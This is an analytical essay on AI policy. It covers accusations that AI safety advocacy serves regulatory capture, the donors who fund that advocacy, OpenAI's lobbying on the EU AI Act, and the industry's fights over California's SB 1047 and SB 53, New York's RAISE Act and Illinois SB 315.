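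Anthropic became the main company accused of using safety advocacy for regulatory capture. In October 2025 Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted by 404 Media) and said he was deeply afraid of where it was heading. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

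Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said in a conciliatory statement, quoted by Crypto News Navigator, that both sides wanted AI to benefit Americans and wanted America to keep its lead.

Sacks was responding to Clark's essay, but his complaint was about legislation. Two weeks earlier, California had enacted a safety law that Anthropic had endorsed. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, describes the outburst as the latest stage of a frustration that had been growing for months. Had Clark not published the essay, the quarrel would probably have started a few weeks later.

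The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that by April 2026, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump were accusing "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Three years earlier, OpenAI had been the main company suspected of seeking regulatory capture. Companies evidently find the accusation useful against each other, whatever its merits.

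### Following the donors

Other critics looked at who pays the advocates. On 13 October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the grant-maker where Holden Karnofsky argued for quiet persuasion in 2016. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

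The fellowships came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year posts in government or think tanks. Most of its fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that the institute started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

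Bordelon linked this money to regulatory capture through the funder's ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI an early grant. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company in 2025. Deborah Raji, who studies how to hold AI developers accountable, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime and that it would entrench existing monopolies. The New American, a right-wing magazine, repeated her remarks and also reported a denial by Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, that the foundation had any say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

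The funding records show that the money went to Horizon and that Horizon's fellows worked in offices that deal with AI, but not whether any fellow changed a bill or any company profited. Levine's denial doesn't settle the matter, because a foundation that pays for experts on a subject it cares about doesn't need to give them orders. The fellows were also a small share of the people working on AI policy in Washington, where industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Still, a member of a senator's staff can have more influence than an outside lobbyist.

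The fellowships followed the norms of quiet advocacy, with well-informed people advising officials without alarming the public, but they still drew criticism. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although it published its grants on its website. Outsiders can see discretion as conspiracy even when the people practising it consider it good manners. However, the exposé appeared after AI safety advocacy went public, and a year earlier few editors would have cared who paid for AI fellows. The public warnings may have exposed the quiet work to attack.

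Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture, has listed hundreds of think tanks, nonprofits, university groups and blogs concerned with existential risk from AI. She traces much of their funding to a few donors, including Moskovitz, the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She puts the total at more than $1 billion and concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

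In November 2025 Sacks used her research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. He cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

Weiss-Blatt is probably right that many of these groups would close if two or three donors lost interest. But the $1 billion covers studying the danger as well as warning people about it, and much of it paid for technical research that hardly anyone outside the field reads. Calling it a propaganda budget would be as misleading as calling the whole income of conservative think tanks the budget of climate denial.

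The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on videos and other online content about AI safety, which would come to $1.2 million over a year. Paying for content can attract a much larger audience. ControlAI, a British campaign group, had just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for one video that it paid someone else to make.

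It doesn't follow that the money turned Americans against AI. Extinction ranked last among the public's worries in Seismic's survey, so if the donors were trying to spread fear of extinction, they had little success. The comparison with China doesn't show that the money changed opinion either. In the Ipsos survey that produced those two figures, Canadians and the Dutch were about as doubtful as Americans, though no one has found a billion-dollar campaign in the Netherlands.

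The collapse of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, made the donors a much easier target. A jury convicted him of fraud three weeks after the Politico report, so opponents could now connect both AI safety research and Anthropic to a convicted fraudster. FTX and its sister company had put about $500 million into Anthropic, and the bankruptcy administrators later sold those shares for more than $1.3 billion.

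Sam Bankman-Fried's crimes bear on the judgement of the movement's leaders, who had held him up as an example of how to do good, but not on whether AI is dangerous. FTX failed before ChatGPT and the public letters appeared, so advocates would have faced this part of the hostility even if they had never warned the public. The scandal was still attached to them in 2026, when their opponents circulated a memo about effective altruism.

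### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

If large AI companies want strict rules that will crush their rivals, we would expect them to ask lawmakers for those rules in private too. The EU's AI Act offers a good test. It sorts AI systems by risk, and the makers of "high risk" systems must meet demanding requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to find out what OpenAI had told European officials while the law was being drafted.

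Three OpenAI employees met the European Commission in June 2022. They were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default. The company sent a seven-page paper that September. The table compares some of its requests with the version of the law that the European Parliament approved in June 2023.

| What OpenAI wanted | What the Parliament approved |
|---|---|
| General-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high risk in themselves | A separate category for powerful general models, with fewer duties |
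| No high-risk label for systems whose text or images could pass for human work | The proposed label was gone |
| Exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | An exemption for systems that only assist human decisions |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so OpenAI's paper may not have been the reason for the outcome. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the law's aims.

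Altman spent the spring of 2023 calling for regulation around the world. In May he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act, then took it back. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that the company boasted about its safety measures but objected as soon as anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

Altman's two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because he had told the Senate that the licence was for much more powerful future systems, and GPT-3 wasn't one. But a company can much more easily support a strict rule for a product it doesn't have yet than accept one for a product it is already selling.

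OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules in Brussels, whereas a bootlegger seeks stricter rules that it can profit from. Google and Microsoft came closest to capture, because they wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that put AI to risky uses, which are often smaller than the companies that build the models. This lobbying began nine months before the pause letter, so the public warnings can't have caused it.

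### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

One company's letters to Brussels are limited evidence for a general conclusion. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with people who follow AI policy closely, including congressional staff, academics, and researchers at American and European think tanks. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Under the paper's definition, industry influence is capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest, whether the policy is too strict or too weak.

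Most of the interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Companies using AI policy against competitors came up in only three interviews, and two of those interviewees doubted that it applied. One thought companies weren't trying to build barriers through regulation because they hadn't yet turned AI into a successful business. The other said worrying about barriers to entry made no sense when training a model might cost a billion dollars, since hardly anyone could enter anyway.

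When Wei and colleagues asked how companies exert influence, agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Companies told officials that regulation would hand victory to China, or that safety and innovation were at odds. The researchers also noted that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. Small companies lobbied too. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, took a stake in the startup Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have spared it. Most interviewees, however, didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy.

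The researchers interviewed only seventeen people, chosen partly for convenience. The interviewees gave opinions, some of which are now out of date. Leading AI companies now earn billions of dollars a year, so they have a business to protect. Someone who distrusts the donor network would add that Kevin Wei was a fellow at RAND, one of the think tanks where Horizon places people.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reached a similar result with a different method. They read 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and found 249 signs of capture, which they sorted using a list of 27 types. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, and complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest were also frequent. Birhane and colleagues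 are severe critics of the industry and set out to find capture, so the total doesn't measure how much of it occurs. But they had no reason to overlook companies that sought stricter rules for their own benefit.

### Which rules would help large companies

The best argument for the charge holds regardless of anyone's motives in 2023. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract people seeking protection long after its founders had left, even if nobody was corrupt. These would include AI companies, but also lawyers, universities, hospitals and media companies whose work AI might take. An agency that Congress created to prevent extinction could end up stopping a cheap program from giving legal advice. The AI industry is also prone to capture because it changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources,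 and regulators know much less than the people they regulate.

A licensing requirement is the clearest example of a rule that could help large companies, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed one in September 2023. But legislators can protect small companies by exempting them. California's SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to build, and The Signal (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied heavily against it, which companies don't usually do when a rule would benefit them.

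Smaller companies can lose their exemptions over time, though. If a law sets its limit in computing power alone, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in five years, and smaller companies will fall under the law. SB 1047 avoided this by also setting a limit in dollars. An exemption also doesn't help a startup that builds on one of Meta's free models if the law leads Meta to stop giving them away.

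Sacks's charge has a stronger version than the one he made. One of Wei's interviewees suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money to catch up. If a safety law required every leading developer to do $20 million worth of testing a year, and Anthropic already did $18 million worth, the law would cost Anthropic $2 million a year and a careless rival up to $20 million. Startups would be unaffected, but Anthropic would gain an advantage over Meta. Moskovitz and Tallinn, who fund much of the safety movement, were early investors in Anthropic and would also benefit.

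This is a real conflict of interest, and advocates should expect people to bring it up. Whether it amounts to capture depends on whether the tests are worth doing. A law that makes every company run them is a good law if they prevent a catastrophe, and in that case the careful company deserves its advantage. If the danger is imaginary, the tests waste money and hurt Anthropic's competitors. So the accusation can't replace the argument about whether AI is dangerous, although people often use it that way.

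AI companies may have influenced safety advocates more than the advocates have served the companies. In the article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety, said that advocates don't raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many of them were too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. Advocates who rely on quiet persuasion need access, which a company can withdraw at any time. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, has complained that effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns like hers for fear of losing influence inside the companies.

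## Industry lobbying against state AI safety bills

A company that lobbies against a bill usually has to say which parts it dislikes, which makes its objections more specific than an accusation of regulatory capture. Most of the evidence from lobbying comes from the states, because Congress had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk by the summer of 2026. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, and New York's passed the RAISE Act in 2025. All three bills applied to the few companies that build the most powerful models and dealt with disasters such as a biological weapon made with AI's help. They differed in how much they required of companies, how much publicity they got, and how hard the industry fought them.

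### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement on AI extinction risk, so opponents could easily connect the bill with warnings about extinction. The bill's findings cover weapons and cyberattacks rather than extinction.

In its final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model if training it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It also applied to a model that someone made by adapting one of these, if the adaptation took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. The developer had four main duties:

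1. Before training, protect the model against theft, make sure it could be shut down quickly, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it.
2. Before release, test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable.
3. Every year, hire an outside auditor and send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive.
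4. Report any serious safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours.

A critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered destruction on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, and other similarly serious harms. Harm didn't count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

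If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could sue for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximums would be $100 million and $300 million. A court could add damages, including punitive ones. Developers had a duty to take reasonable care, so they wouldn't have been liable for every disaster. A court would consider how good a developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies.

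Opponents called the shutdown rule a "kill switch" and said it would end open-source AI. The final text applied the rule only to copies the developer still controlled, so Meta wouldn't have had to switch off models that others had downloaded. Open-source developers had a better objection to the rule on releasing models, which required a company to consider whether altered copies of its model might cause a catastrophe. If no test could rule this out, a careful company might never publish its best models.

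### How the opposition grew

The state senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and the dispute was most bitter after that. Wiener told the magazine that he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is", and compared it to the feud between the Jets and the Sharks in *West Side Story*.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) launched a website, stopsb1047.com. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the site had a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives and a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". The startup school Y Combinator organised a letter from founders. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, started a petition, as Politico reported in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024).

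Y Combinator's main argument, quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024), was that people who misuse a model should be responsible for the misuse, because its developers can't predict everything it might do. The founders added that California's budget depends on taxing capital gains, so losing even a few startups would hurt the state. Wiener answered in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that leaving wouldn't help, since the bill covered anyone who did business in California.

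Nearly all the founders who opposed the bill ran companies too small for it to cover. Many relied on free models that Meta might have stopped publishing, and some may have believed their investors' more alarming claims about the bill.

In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda*, which called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. They promised to support or oppose politicians of either party on that issue alone. They objected to AI regulation, but also to the treatment of cryptocurrency and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. A firm with those priorities would probably have fought a law like SB 1047 even if nobody had warned that AI could cause human extinction.

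Large companies opposed the bill too. Meta argued it would discourage the release of open-source models, Google sent legislators its objections, and OpenAI said the federal government should deal with such risks.

In August several Democrats in Congress joined the opposition. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that she rarely commented on state bills and "had not expected SB 1047" to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She thought the bill focused too much on existential risk and too little on demonstrated harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Wiener complained in his reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns.

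Lofgren and seven House colleagues then asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, and Nancy Pelosi called it "ill informed". Garrison Lovely, a journalist who supported the bill, argues in *Lies and deception* that its opponents relied on each other's authority. Pelosi cited the other representatives and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the representatives while making few arguments of its own.

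The bill also had the support of Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, and a group of Hollywood actors. By the end of August it was probably the best-known state technology bill in the country, in good part because of its opponents.

### Could developers have gone to jail?

The founders' letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Wiener called this "categorically false".

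The claim was based on a provision in early versions of the bill that made developers certify, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with its safety rules. According to Politico, the founders reasoned that if someone later misused a model, the certificate would turn out to be wrong and its author would have committed perjury. But perjury in California means wilfully stating something you know to be false, so an engineer who tested a model honestly and missed a danger would not have committed it.

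Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a more careful version of the claim in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, which warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new regulator could lead to jail. This was roughly true of deliberate lies. On 2 August, the firm's chief legal officer answered Wiener's complaint with a 14-page letter. The firm called his aim of protecting Californians "laudable" but argued that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI (a16z, 2024). Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024) reports that the letter also accused Wiener of making legal claims that didn't fit a plain reading of his own bill.

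Wiener removed the perjury provision that month. The final text requires a signed statement of compliance and provides for civil penalties. Supporters gave up little, since the attorney general could still sue a company that lied, but by then the claim that developers could go to jail had been circulating for two months. The claim was effective partly because it made a rule about a few rich companies look like a threat to any programmer.

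### What Anthropic changed

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. Its main worry was the proposed Frontier Model Division, a regulator that would have issued detailed safety guidance. The state could also have punished companies for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic considered this premature because nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. It preferred that each company write its own safety protocol, which courts would examine if something went wrong.

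Legislators accepted much of this in mid-August. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that they removed the division from the bill and narrowed enforcement before harm occurs, though the bill still let another state agency set binding rules for auditors. On 21 August Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but listed its remaining concerns.

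The amendments made the bill less useful against the worst disasters. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company from causing damage it can afford to pay for. It deters less if the damage would exceed everything the company owns, and not at all if nobody survives to sue. Advocates who feared extinction therefore gave up a part of the bill that mattered to them, and got one company's cautious support in return.

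Most opponents didn't relent. OpenAI announced its opposition after the amendments, and the House Science Committee Democrats continued to object in a published letter to the Assembly's speaker. Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Although the bill became weaker between May and August, the number of state senators voting against it rose from one to nine, probably because it had become likely to pass and lobbyists had started pressing senators to oppose it.

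### Polls that asked different questions

Each side produced polls to show that Californians agreed with it. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found in July 2024 that 59 percent supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. Its question described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they did not take appropriate precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. Its pollsters had first told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying state bureaucrats, and that companies might leave California.

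The Chamber's question was the more misleading, because the bill exempted small startups. But respondents probably knew little about SB 1047 before a pollster described it, so even the fairer poll mostly measured whether safety tests sounded good to people. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Economic Security California Action accused him in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) of defying the voters. But Newsom ran little risk, because people can support a bill in a poll without caring enough to punish a governor for vetoing it.

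### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, didn't dismiss the danger. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that California had no business regulating AI. He gave three main objections:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. It could therefore give the public a "false sense of security".
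- It took no account of whether a company used its model in a risky setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions.
- It wasn't based on enough evidence about what AI systems can do and where they are heading.

He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. At a conference earlier that month, he had spoken about a possible "chilling effect" on the industry.

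Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, that it covered only large models, is hard to take at face value. A law that also covered small models would have burdened the startups that were asking him for a veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and puts most of its duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. If targeting large models had been the problem, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. His defenders can reasonably answer that a crude threshold does less harm in a law that requires less, but then the problem with SB 1047 was how much it required.

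### SB 53 and the retreat to transparency

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's leaders. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls SB 53 a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047.

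SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*, they must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the law protects employees who reveal dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the law contains no shutdown requirement or mandatory audit. The law also doesn't prohibit companies from releasing dangerous models.

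The state senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). That version dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener didn't add the transparency rules until July, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for them. In a later analysis, the committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless it was amended, while Anthropic supported it.

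Industry resistance to SB 53 was much quieter than the opposition to SB 1047 in 2024, but some of it succeeded. Late amendments kept companies' assessments of the models they use internally out of public view and stopped cities and counties from passing their own rules. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as good for innovation.

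### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI said it hadn't opposed SB 53, but it was in a bitter dispute with some of the law's supporters. In early August 2025 it subpoenaed Encode, the small nonprofit that had sponsored both of Wiener's bills, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). Calvin made this public in October, accusing the company of intimidation and saying it had demanded his private messages about SB 53.

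Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, received similar demands at his home in Oklahoma. In Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025), he says he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had only asked whether Musk was funding him. Instead, the company asked about every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

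OpenAI defended its subpoenas by saying that Musk was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company and that Encode had taken his side in court. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were meant to find out whether competitors were behind its critics. He called delivery by a sheriff standard practice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

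That explains why OpenAI asked Encode about Musk, but not why it needed Calvin's correspondence on a state safety bill. It also doesn't explain the other subpoenas well. Particle News' *OpenAI’s Subpoenas Draw Backlash From Nonprofits in Musk Lawsuit* counts at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas, six of which had taken no part in the lawsuit. Some of the groups said they had trouble getting insurance afterwards. Legal trouble can seriously harm an organisation with three employees even if it has done nothing wrong.

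The subpoenas are among the most aggressive things an AI company has done to safety advocates, and in a sense they are evidence that outspokenness provokes retaliation. But the seven groups that received them had in common their criticism of OpenAI's restructuring, which affected a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. One of the seven, the San Francisco Foundation, is a community charity that doesn't campaign about extinction.

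### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress attracted heavy spending by the AI industry. The bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

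New York's governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes the following year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to decide, which gave lobbyists six months to try to persuade her. She opened negotiations with text copied almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025), and legislators accepted most of it.

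Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, eight days after President Trump issued an order against state AI laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). The agreed amendments became law in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* reports that they reduced the number of companies covered and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The amendments also cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models.

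In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors celebrated winning "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". The lobbyists also had reason to be pleased. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, welcomed the law's alignment with California as "a positive step".

The outcomes in California and New York are hard to compare because the two states have different procedures. Newsom had to sign or veto SB 1047 as written, while Hochul could rewrite the RAISE Act and still claim success. Equally strong opposition could therefore have led to a veto in California and a mild law in New York.

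### The bills of 2026

Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Michigan bill, and found that by the summer of 2025 legislators had moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. In 2026, Illinois legislators tried to go a little further.

OpenAI and Anthropic began the year on opposite sides of an Illinois bill, SB 3444. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), OpenAI supported the bill, under which a developer wouldn't be liable if its model helped to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. This protection would apply only if the developer had published a safety plan and hadn't caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a different bill. Anat Lior, who studies AI liability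 at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for very dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on whether the company meant any harm.

The bill that passed, SB 315, resembles the laws in California and New York, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are following their own safety plans. SB 1047 had included audits, but advocates failed to get them into the later California and New York laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls OpenAI's support "a sudden change of heart". OpenAI described similar laws in several large states as "reverse federalism", meaning that together they would create a national standard.

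The trade groups Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed SB 315 because there were no certified auditors or agreed standards for them to apply, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. One critic complained in committee that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators then specified who could serve as an auditor, WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports. They also postponed the deadline to 2028 at the request of a group that included Anthropic and Republican senators.

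The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (*Illinois Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill Requiring Audits of AI Companies*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the law, told WTTW that a company could pass its audit by following a bad plan.

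Other states did less. Connecticut passed a law covering frontier developers after two broader AI bills had failed, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending in the spring. By October the free-market American Enterprise Institute was also defending mandatory transparency, calling it "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

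### Did opponents react to extinction talk or to liability?

The table compares the four bills. Its description of public attention is a rough judgement because nobody has counted the coverage of all four in the same way.

| Bill | Public attention | Largest fine for a repeat violation | Other strict terms | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (final text) | Very high | 30% of the cost of training computation, plus damages | Release ban, shutdown, yearly audit | Investors, startups, Meta, Google, OpenAI, members of Congress | Vetoed |
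| RAISE Act (as passed) | Moderate | $30 million | Release ban | Heavy lobbying by technology companies | Rewritten, then signed |
| SB 53 | Moderate | $1 million | None comparable | Mostly trade groups | Signed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Low to moderate | $3 million | Yearly audit | Trade groups, but not OpenAI or Anthropic | Signed |

The strictness of the bills explains the opposition better than how much advocates talked about extinction. Advocates didn't become quieter in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. If warnings of extinction had driven the resistance, SB 53 should have been harder to pass than SB 1047, but it was much easier. The RAISE Act never became as famous as SB 1047, yet companies lobbied hard against it until Hochul removed its costliest provisions. In Illinois, OpenAI accepted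 outside audits the same spring it asked for protection from lawsuits over catastrophes, which suggests it was more worried about liability than about scrutiny.

But liability can't explain everyone who joined in. The founders who signed Y Combinator's letter faced no fines under SB 1047, and Lofgren had no company to protect. Her complaint about existential risk was about the advocates' central idea, and she might not have objected to a bill with the same penalties for privacy breaches. The opposition of so many people with little at stake is the best evidence in these cases that publicity provoked opponents, although many of them were recruited by investors who did have something at stake.

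There is also evidence of a general dislike of technology regulation. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reports that governors had vetoed or derailed earlier AI bills, including some on biased algorithms, because they thought the bills were too hard on the industry. Virginia's governor vetoed one of these in 2025. The bills did not concern human extinction, and AI safety advocates played little part in them.

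Three cases, or four with Illinois, are too few to show which explanation is right, because the bills differ in so many ways that almost any combination of two causes can be made to fit. SB 1047 was both the strictest bill and the most famous, so it fits an explanation based on strictness or one based on fame. Its fame also came partly from the opposition, since a16z's campaign put the bill in the news. The cases aren't independent, because Wiener wrote SB 53 with the veto in mind, Hochul copied SB 53, and Illinois legislators copied both states. By 2025 companies had also learned that they could tolerate transparency rules, and many had shifted their hopes to federal preemption, which would override state laws.

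The opposition is also hard to measure. Companies that lobby in California report their quarterly spending and the bills they discussed, but they don't have to break down the spending by bill. Counting letters and websites gives too much weight to vocal opponents, because a company that persuades a committee chair in private leaves very little evidence.

These bills also got far enough to have names, sponsors and newspaper coverage. A strict bill that a legislator dropped after a few private calls from lobbyists would be a better test of whether discretion protects advocates, but hardly anyone would have heard of it.

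## How the opposition reached federal policy

Opponents of AI safety rules did better in the White House than they had in state capitals. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order had required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and to share their safety test results. Congress had passed nothing similar, so the revocation ended the main federal reporting requirement for frontier developers.

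Three weeks later, at an international AI summit in Paris, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also repeated the charge of regulatory capture, advising governments to be suspicious when a large incumbent asks for safety rules.

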